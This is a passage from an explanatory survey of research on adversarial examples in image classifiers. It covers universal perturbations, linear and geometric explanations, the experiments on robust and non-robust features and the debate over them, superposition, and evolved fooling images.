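The researchers then added the change to 50,000 photographs that the algorithm had not used. The change could alter each pixel value by at most 10 steps out of 255.

| Network the change was built for | Labels changed in that network | Labels changed in the five others |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9% to 74.0% |
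| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1% to 71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8% to 73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6% to 73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2% to 46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5% to 50.5% |

Even a change computed from 500 photographs, fewer than one for each ImageNet class, flipped over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the boundary between labels to explain why a single small change can flip the labels of many images. The smallest change that flips an image's label moves it straight toward the nearest part of the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the boundary is flat, so these smallest changes all lie along one line. If the boundary near each image faced an unrelated direction, the changes would be scattered across all dimensions, and no single change could flip many more labels than random noise does.

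CaffeNet fell between these extremes. Most of its arrows lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the image space. A random change within the 100 main dimensions of that smaller space flipped nearly 38% of labels. A random change of the same length in the whole image space flipped 10%, and the optimised change flipped 85%. The network's boundary therefore has similar orientations around very different photographs, as the linear explanation would predict, although it is not flat.

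Five more rounds of training VGG-F, with universal changes added to about half the photographs, reduced the success rate of a newly computed universal change only from 93.7% to 76.2%. Repeating the procedure did not reduce it further.

### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that although the attack's effect, εmn, grows with the number of pixels, the original score w·x can grow just as fast, in which case the attack gains nothing relative to the score it has to overturn. They trained one linear SVM to separate 3s from 7s in 28 by 28 pixel MNIST images, and another on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. To make the SVM misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed a change with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in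 both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels made the classifier no easier to fool.

They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who starts with a black right half and follows the classifier's gradient turns that half grey at the decision boundary and then white, so people would change their answer along with the classifier. A linear classifier with thousands of inputs can therefore use the same feature as people.

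A further objection is that the linear classifiers Goodfellow and colleagues fooled on MNIST may not have the same weakness as the classifier they fooled with the panda image. The changes to the MNIST digits were plainly visible, and to Tanay and Griffin they looked like an average 3 minus an average 7. The change to the panda was invisible in the image and looked like fine-grained noise when viewed on its own.

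Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that the boundary tilts. Suppose all images of one class are at the point (1, 0) and all images of the other are at (−1, 0). A classifier that takes the sign of the first coordinate gets every image right, and its boundary is a distance of 1 from each class. A classifier that takes the sign of the first coordinate plus 100 times the second also gets every image right, because the second coordinate is always zero in the data, but its boundary is only about 0.01 from each class. The two classifiers perform identically on ordinary test images, but an attacker can flip the second classifier's output by slightly changing the second coordinate.

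Real images offer many such directions. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that when data lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off that surface. By the estimate given earlier, photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class spread over only about 10 of 3,072 dimensions, so a classifier could tilt in thousands of directions with little loss of accuracy.

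*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrects the linear explanation but keeps its main idea. Engineers start a network with random weights, which they make smaller when there are more inputs, typically about 1/√n for n inputs, to keep the scores from growing. With m = 1/√n, the attack moves the score by ε√n instead of by an amount proportional to n. For the 150,528-value photograph and an ε of 0.007, that is about 2.7. Random weights have no relation to the image, so the terms in the original score mostly cancel, and the score stays roughly constant as n grows. More pixels therefore give the attack an advantage.

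The two calculations disagree because they assume different weights. Tanay and Griffin's SVM had smooth weights that followed the shapes of the digits, so the score grew along with the attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved their result for nearly all common network designs at the start of training, when the weights are random. In their experiments, the effect persisted after training but weakened under strong regularisation, which uses penalties to keep the network's response smooth. Tanay and Griffin also found that stronger regularisation made their linear classifiers harder to fool.

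The best test of image size so far supports Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, at least for deep networks. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same images to several sizes and trained separate networks on each size. For each size, they took the most robust of 16 models and measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Increasing the size from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels reduced the required change about sixfold for pictures of food and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures that the networks had to sort by generator. However, the larger images also contained finer detail, unlike Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, and the networks may have come to rely on it. The experiment can't separate the effect of this detail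 from that of dimension.

### Geometry in high dimensions

The arguments so far attribute adversarial examples to a fault in the classifier, but others attribute them to the space of images, where any classifier might be vulnerable. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this with an artificial task in which a classifier decides whether a point lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points only along the surface of the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from their starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

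The theorem explains how errors can be rare and still lie close to correctly classified points. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the inner sphere. Those errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. In three dimensions, with the equator at height 0 and the pole at height 1, the cap extends down only to 0.98, so most of the sphere is far from it.

In n dimensions, however, the height of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so nearly all the points crowd around the equator. A cap that contains 1% of them must reach down to 2.33 standard deviations. For n = 500 that is a height of 0.10, and a typical point is then only about 0.1 away from an error. In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

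Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where p is the accuracy and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations (2.33 for 99%). Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task, the largest with eight hidden layers and 29 million weights. All came close to the greatest distance that the theorem allows for their error rates.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and a classifier can avoid all errors on this task. One of the three designs, a network with a single hidden layer that squares its inputs, learned a perfect solution when it had unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also describes a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres, and this classifier needed only a modest amount of data.

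Robustness could improve more on real images than on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 from the digits on average. Geometry therefore does not force errors on MNIST to be as close as they are.

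*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) goes further, with a theorem that covers even perfect classifiers. Images are points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Take any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube's volume to a class. The share of that class's images that are either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a different label is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

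Here U is the peak density of the class, which is higher when its images are concentrated in a small part of the cube than when they are spread evenly through it. If they are spread evenly over half the cube, U is 2, and at least 98.6% of them are misclassified or lie within a distance of 1 of an image that the classifier labels differently. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a change of that size, spread evenly, alters each value by less than one step out of 255.

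Photographs are far more concentrated than this. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class in the tightest box aligned with its main directions of variation. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box filled about e⁻²⁴⁵⁸ of the cube, so U is at least e²⁴⁵⁸. With U that large, the formula gives an uninformative negative number until a typical pixel value changes by about half the range from black to white. Attacks on their networks typically needed changes of between a thousandth and a hundredth of that range. To estimate the volumes, the researchers had to add many rotated, cropped and filtered copies of each photograph, but the estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the formula to be informative about changes that small.

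*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if most of the images in at least one class lie within a tiny share of the input space's volume. Photographs appear to meet this condition, but it is not sufficient, because the classes must also lie far enough apart. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates concentration of measure from samples of real data and concludes that it cannot be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

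### Random convolutional networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, make assumptions about the network rather than about how images are distributed. Their convolutional network gives one of two labels according to the sign of its output, and its weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, as they are before training. They prove that for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step flips the sign with at least 95% probability. If most of the input values are not close to zero, the step's length is on the order of ‖x‖/√n, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector and n is the number of values in it. For a photograph with 150,528 values, that is 1/388 of the image's length, times a constant that depends on the network's design.

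A simplified version of the proof uses three properties that a random network has with high probability: its output is at most some constant a, its gradient at the input is at least some constant C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the input. If an attacker follows the gradient for that distance, the slope stays at least 2C/3, so the output changes by at least 2C/3 × 2a/C = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips.

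The theorem requires the number of layers to stay fixed as the images grow, and no layer can be much wider than the one before it. The function applied after each layer must also be smooth, which excludes the standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero but allows smoothed versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for the standard function too. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) had already proved, without restricting layer widths, that small changes can flip the output, but those changes were larger and the proof gave no way to find them.

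The most restrictive assumption is that the weights are random. An untrained network has learned nothing about ostriches or buses, so the direction that flips its output cannot be a faint ostrich texture. This shows that steep directions unrelated to any real feature can produce flips, which is one of the two explanations that the attack experiments could not distinguish. It doesn't show that flips in trained networks arise the same way. Two networks with independent random weights would have unrelated steep directions, so the transfer of adversarial examples between trained networks must come from something they learned. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* lists theorems about trained networks, but they cover only networks of depth two.

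### Why people are spared

This mathematics does not explain why people still see a panda. The formula εmn applies to anything that adds up many weighted inputs, as nerve cells roughly do. Either some feature of human vision keeps the small contributions from adding up, or they do add up for changes that nobody has been able to search for. The formula does not determine which is true.

The geometric theorems are even weaker evidence of a difference between people and networks, because they apply to every way of dividing images into classes, including the way people do it. If photographs of pandas were spread evenly through the cube, nearly every one would be less than one step per pixel value away from an image that people would not call a panda. This is very hard to believe, since people can't see changes that small. Human vision is therefore a reason to think that photographs violate the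 theorem's assumptions and that a robust classifier is possible.

The spheres experiment is further evidence, after the linear classifiers, that depth is not the cause. A network with one hidden layer had nearly the same relation between error rate and distance as one with eight. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that depth could help, because a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and changes only in between, which a linear classifier cannot do.

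Training may not find such a function, or even keep it, when the network can represent it. When Gilmer and colleagues trained their single-hidden-layer network on a million points instead of an unlimited supply, more than 300 of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were wrong. The errors cancelled on typical points, so the network still made no mistakes in 20 million tests, but an attacker could find points where they did not cancel. In another run, the team started the network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell, and adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

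## Training experiments: which features classifiers rely on

Attacks alone can't show whether the change that turns a bus into an "ostrich" contains a faint pattern found in real ostriches or exploits a quirk of the network. To distinguish these possibilities, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trained new networks on images in which only such changes matched the labels, then tested them on ordinary photographs. If the changes only exploit quirks of the original network, a new network should learn nothing useful from them.

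### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale f to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

where E is the average over images and their labels. A feature is γ-robustly useful if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

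E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Suppose cats are labeled +1 and dogs −1. Two features, ear shape and a faint texture, both average 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs, so each has a usefulness of 0.8. If the largest allowed change can move the ear-shape value by 0.3, the usefulness of ear shape under attack is still 0.5. If a change of the same size can move the texture value by 2, the usefulness of texture falls to −1.2.

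In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for its usefulness, so it does not favor ear shape over texture.

### Training on images rebuilt from a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues used a robust classifier to filter out non-robust features, because nobody can list all the features in a photograph and delete the non-robust ones directly. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 by adversarial training, which means generating new adversarial examples against the network as it learns and training it on them. Each perturbation had an L2 norm of at most 0.5.

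For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels to solve

minimise ‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂

where g gives the output of the robust network's last hidden layer. The rebuilt image xᵣ therefore looks much like x to the robust network, and it got x's label. The starting image had no connection with that label, so whatever remained of it should have been uninformative. As a control, the team also rebuilt the images using an ordinarily trained network. They then trained new networks on each set and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

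| Training images | Training method | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the images rebuilt from the robust network produced a partly robust classifier, even though the training included no attacks. A classifier's vulnerability therefore depends on the training images as well as the training method.

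Later tests showed that this robustness is limited. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the procedure and measured a robust accuracy of 18.9% under AutoAttack with the same L2 budget of 0.5. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, used an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Their network trained on rebuilt images scored 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

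Crawford and colleagues think that the network trained on the "robust" images still learned non-robust features. When they rebuilt the images again using this network, the results resembled those from an ordinary network. They argue that a robust feature can be a combination of many non-robust ones, which a new network can still learn separately. If so, filtering a dataset gives researchers only partial control over the features a network learns.

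### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues' more surprising result came from training images with labels that look wrong to people. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, then labelled it as that class. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the image in many small gradient steps and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds a set limit. Their limit, an L2 distance of 0.5, allows an average change of about 2.3 per colour value on a scale of 0 to 255.

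In one version, they chose the new class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in a fixed order, so they labelled every bird "cat" and every cat "deer". They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. They then trained new networks on the relabelled images and tested them on unaltered images with the correct labels.

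| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained on CIFAR-10 images with shifted labels classified 43.7% of test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. Every training image labelled "cat" was a picture of a bird with a tiny change added, so only that change could have taught the network to recognise cats. A person who learned from the same labels would learn to call birds "cats" and would get nearly every test image wrong.

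The shifted labels also let the researchers compare the two kinds of feature, because the visible features supported one answer and the added changes supported another. On ordinary test images, the network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2%. When the team used a robust network to make the altered images instead, the network trained on them gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%.

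Two further results make it unlikely that the earlier finding was an accident. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set for the same ten classes, the networks trained on random labels scored 55% and those trained on shifted labels scored 44%. The team also trained five network designs on the images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This suggests that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same non-robust features.

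### If classifiers use real patterns that people ignore

On this account, a network fooled by an adversarial example has learned patterns that do predict the label on new photographs, and the attacker has changed those patterns. The network would then differ from people in the features it uses. More accurate training alone would not remove that difference, so researchers would have to specify which features the network should ignore. Ilyas and colleagues write that "a tail" or "ears" are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

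These patterns hold in the dataset and in new images of the same kind, but they may come from how people collected or processed the photographs rather than from the animals themselves.

Other evidence doesn't depend on attacks. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer trained models on only the high-frequency component of images, the finest detail, which looks meaningless to people. The models still learned to classify, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019).

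### Objections to the relabelling experiment

The online journal *Distill* published those replies along with the criticisms. One objection is that the altered images might contain faint traces of features that people use. Suppose one such robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature would average zero across those images without the attack. The attack raises the average to +0.1, and a network could learn to recognise cats from that.

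*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimates that robust features explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy with random labels. They can't explain the result with shifted labels, because the images labelled "dog" would all be cats with a robust feature value of about 0.9, so that feature would still point to the wrong class. The 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% with random labels, even though it is lower.

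In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it also generalised to the original test set. He argues that the relabelling experiment is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the two experiments work the same way. If a model mislabels horses on grass as frogs, a new model can learn from those errors that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true.

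Wallace showed that labels that look wrong can still carry information about visible features, such as a green background. But the wrong labels in his experiment depended on what was in each image. In the shifted version of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, the label depended only on the original class, so the useful information had to come from the alteration.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

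Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that a new network cannot learn from. He trained one network f to attack and ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, from different starting weights. For an image x with correct label y and target class t, he searched within the budget for a change that would minimise

loss(f, x, t) + average of loss(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten networks correct. A pattern that is truly predictive of class t should affect all the networks, so this search avoids such patterns. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack fooled f 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

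He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, using both kinds of attack.

| Attack used to alter the training images | Test images given the correct label | Test images given the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 2.8% | 70.8% |

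Networks trained on Nakkiran's images learned the visible features and almost nothing else, so some adversarial examples are specific to one network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs would not remove the problem. They add that their explanation of transfer predicts examples that neither transfer to other networks nor teach a new one.

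They also cite the 43.7% against 16.2% as evidence that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones. Nakkiran's PGD results complicate this, because the order reversed in his L-infinity version, with 40.4% for visible features and 23.7% for non-robust ones. Which kind dominates seems to depend on the attack and its perturbation budget.

Nakkiran also made a task that he believes has no non-robust features. Every image is all black or all white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But an 18-layer network, trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, failed on almost all test images after changes of 0.01. To fit the wrong labels, it had to learn a function that changes steeply. The network was robust when he stopped training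 after one pass through the data.

He also objects to the formal definition, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. In Tanay and Griffin's tilted-boundary example, the first coordinate is a robust feature, and the first coordinate plus 100 times the second is its non-robust counterpart. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructs features of this kind that combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile one.

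The definition counts such mixtures as non-robust features, as Engstrom and colleagues admit, but the experiment with shifted labels rules them out as the full explanation. An attack on the tilted classifier changes only the second coordinate, which is zero in every test image. A new classifier trained on the relabelled points could therefore use only the first coordinate at test time, and it would have learned to associate that coordinate with the wrong class. It would get every test image wrong, whereas the CIFAR-10 network got 43.7% right.

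### How many adversarial examples use real features

Crawford and colleagues replicated the results from both sides of this dispute in 2026. Networks trained on PGD-altered CIFAR-10 images scored 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted labels. With Nakkiran's method, the scores were 11.3% and 7.8%.

They also estimated how common each kind of adversarial example is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different starting weights and measured how much the attack changed the four networks' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near zero means the attack exploited a bug in one network.

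On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at a budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. Many of the smallest successful changes therefore exploit bugs, while larger attacks mostly alter features that the networks share. The scale may overstate the role of real features, because networks of the same design could share a quirk unrelated to the data.

Two other tests support the distinction between bugs and non-robust features by showing that they respond to different remedies. The team first altered adversarial examples with the random crops, flips, rotations and colour shifts used in training. Ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, but 85.7% of examples built by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label. The team then tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when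 the weights change slightly. It cut the share of low-scoring examples at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average L2 change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 in an adversarially trained network.

### Are non-robust features useful for anything else?

Li and colleagues argue that non-robust features should not be called useful if they have been tested only on the kind of task they came from. They used robust and ordinary classifiers to rebuild CIFAR-10 images, then trained networks on each set of images by four methods. One method was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels and trained networks to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the features each label-free network had learned.

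Li and colleagues scored each method by dividing its accuracy by its accuracy with ordinary images, then took the lowest of the four scores. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

This result weakens the idea that ears and imperceptible textures are equally good features. It doesn't refute the relabelling experiment, because a pattern can predict labels well and still help little in filling in a hidden patch. The result also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They transferred easily between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Networks may therefore share weaknesses more because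 of their training method than because of their design.

### Shapes hidden in the noise

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, and a single adversarial change usually looks like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that this noise contained hidden but recognisable shapes. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and made ten copies of each, adding slightly different random noise to each copy. They attacked every copy with each of 270 networks, then averaged the 2,700 resulting changes for each photograph.

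The averaged changes showed outlines of the original objects, such as a shark or a frog. Twelve people viewed each one, scaled up to make it visible, and picked a class from the list of 20. After the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scorers in each group, the rest were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A network not used in the attacks correctly classified 56.0% of the averaged changes, but only 5.5% of the changes made against a single network.

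The part of the averaged change inside the object's outline also causes much of the loss in accuracy. Four test networks classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. When the team kept only the part inside the outline, accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The part outside the outline reduced it only to between 60.6% and 69.0%.

So at least some of what an attack changes is a faint version of something people can recognise. In these cases, the network may use the same feature as people but react to much smaller changes in it.

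However, these attacks aimed only to make the networks wrong, not to produce a chosen class, and the shapes were mostly negatives of the object already in the picture, which lower its contrast. The relabelling experiment depends on what an attack adds from another class, since an outline of a bird could not have taught a network to recognise cats. Menn and colleagues report that attacks aimed at a chosen class tend to add features of that class. Averaging also removes whatever is specific to one network, so a clear average shows little about how much of any single change is recognisable.

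### Superposition

Another proposal attributes the weakness to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 units has only 20 perpendicular directions. If it represents 100 features as directions, some must overlap, and activating one feature slightly activates others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction fᵢ, it adds aᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ) to the apparent strength of feature j. This overlap causes little trouble when few features are active at once, because the network can learn to ignore small values.

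An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. If 100 features each overlap with "ostrich" by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the "ostrich" feature rises by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation, many small contributions add up, but here they come from features unrelated to ostriches.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported that vulnerability rises with superposition in very small networks, but left open how much this explains adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial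 training, conversely, reduced superposition. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to vulnerability in toy models.

The evidence from real image networks is less direct, because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in them or measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to approximate a layer's output with a few active features at a time. The approximations were more accurate for robust versions of ResNet-18 than for the ordinary one, which would fit with the robust versions having less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack that altered the panda raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that adversarial examples may have other causes and that they can't say what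 share superposition explains.

Gorton and Lewis also have to explain why a new network can learn to recognize real cats from altered images of birds. They suggest that the alterations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. But features could overlap differently in different networks, and Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of other designs also learn from the alterations. The explanation therefore works only if features overlap in similar ways across networks, which the experiments on toy models and ResNet-18 do not test. If it is right, networks could use many of the same features as people and still fail because of how they store them.

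### What people use

The relabelling experiment gives good evidence that ordinary networks can recognise objects from patterns too faint for people to notice. It does not measure how much a network relies on these patterns in normal use, when they indicate the same class as visible features such as ears.

None of these experiments measures which features people use. Ilyas and colleagues infer that people ignore non-robust features because the altered images look unchanged. The features they call "robust" are those of a network trained to resist changes of a certain size, and people may not use the same ones. Menn and colleagues did test people, but they asked them to name an enlarged outline from a list, which is a different task from recognising a photograph. A faint pattern could also influence people's judgments without their noticing, and researchers can only test for this by showing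 people altered images and recording their answers.

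## Unrecognisable images and the argument from discriminative training

Most of the experiments described so far slightly changed a picture that people can name. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched instead for any image that a network would label with high confidence. They found abstract patterns and static that people do not recognise as anything, which researchers call fooling images. These are not adversarial examples, because they have no original label that people would still give them.

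Nguyen and colleagues suspected that networks accept unrecognisable images because they learn to tell classes apart without learning what the members of each class look like. This is a plausible explanation for images of static, but it is less clear that it also explains the perturbed panda image.

### Breeding images for a network

Nguyen and colleagues worked with AlexNet and with LeNet, a small convolutional network that misclassified 0.94% of MNIST test digits. Their search program imitates natural selection. For each class, it stores the image that has received the highest confidence so far. At each step it picks a stored image at random, alters it at random, and runs the result through the network. If the altered image scores higher for any class than that class's stored image, it replaces the stored image. A descendant of the best "starfish" can therefore become the best "baseball".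 The program uses only the network's outputs, not its gradient.

The team stored the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, the program stores every pixel value separately, starts from random static and mutates individual values. In the indirect encoding, it stores a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The network contains functions such as sines, which repeat, and Gaussians, which are symmetric, so one mutation can change the whole picture in a regular way.

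The indirect encoding can produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website PicBreeder had used it to breed images by picking the ones they liked in each generation, and AlexNet's top label for an image was often related to the name its breeder had given it. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their own search would also produce recognisable images.

Within 200 generations on MNIST, both encodings produced images that look nothing like handwritten digits but that LeNet classified with a median confidence of 99.99%. Images it classified as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those it classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

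High-confidence images were harder to produce for ImageNet. After 20,000 generations, the static images had a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes, although 45 classes had an image with at least 99% confidence. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, close to AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it classified correctly.

The low figure for static is due more to the search method than to AlexNet. When the team instead followed AlexNet's gradient, starting from an average image with a little noise added, they reached 99.99% confidence for the classes they tried, and the images were still mostly unrecognisable.

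The patterned images share features with the objects AlexNet labels them as. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. People can often see why AlexNet chose a label once they know it, but experiments are needed to test whether they can guess it. Many of the images repeat one element, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell a little. They concluded that networks tend to learn parts and textures rather than the overall structure of an object, since a real remote control has a limited number of buttons. On this reading, a network and a person can use the same feature to identify an object but differ in what else must be present before they name it.

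Fooling images also transfer between networks. Two AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the patterned images, although both were more than 99% confident in only 6.1% of them. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, compared with about 0.1% expected from guessing.

### Teaching a network to reject fooling images

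An obvious remedy is to train the network on fooling images labelled as such. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class to MNIST, put 6,000 patterned fooling images in it, and trained a new LeNet. They then evolved images to fool the new network, added 1,000 of those to the extra class, and trained again. They repeated this until they had fifteen networks, by which time about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. They could still evolve images that fooled the fifteenth network, with a median confidence of 99.15%.

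The same remedy seemed to work on ImageNet. When the team added an extra class of 9,000 patterned images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, the network's median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that patterned images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits.

However, the retrained AlexNet had partly learned to recognise a style of drawing. It put 45 of 70 PicBreeder images in the extra class, even though people could recognise them. The new test images also came from the same encoding as those in the extra class, so the result doesn't show how the network would respond to a different kind of fooling image.

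### Random noise is enough

Goodfellow and colleagues found that random noise can fool a small network without a search. They drew each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

| Classifier | Training data | Error rate on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with a softmax | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
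| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier with a softmax | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

This test is easy to fail. About two-thirds of the values in this noise lie outside MNIST's pixel range of 0 to 1, so no image file could contain it. The static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved stayed within the normal range.

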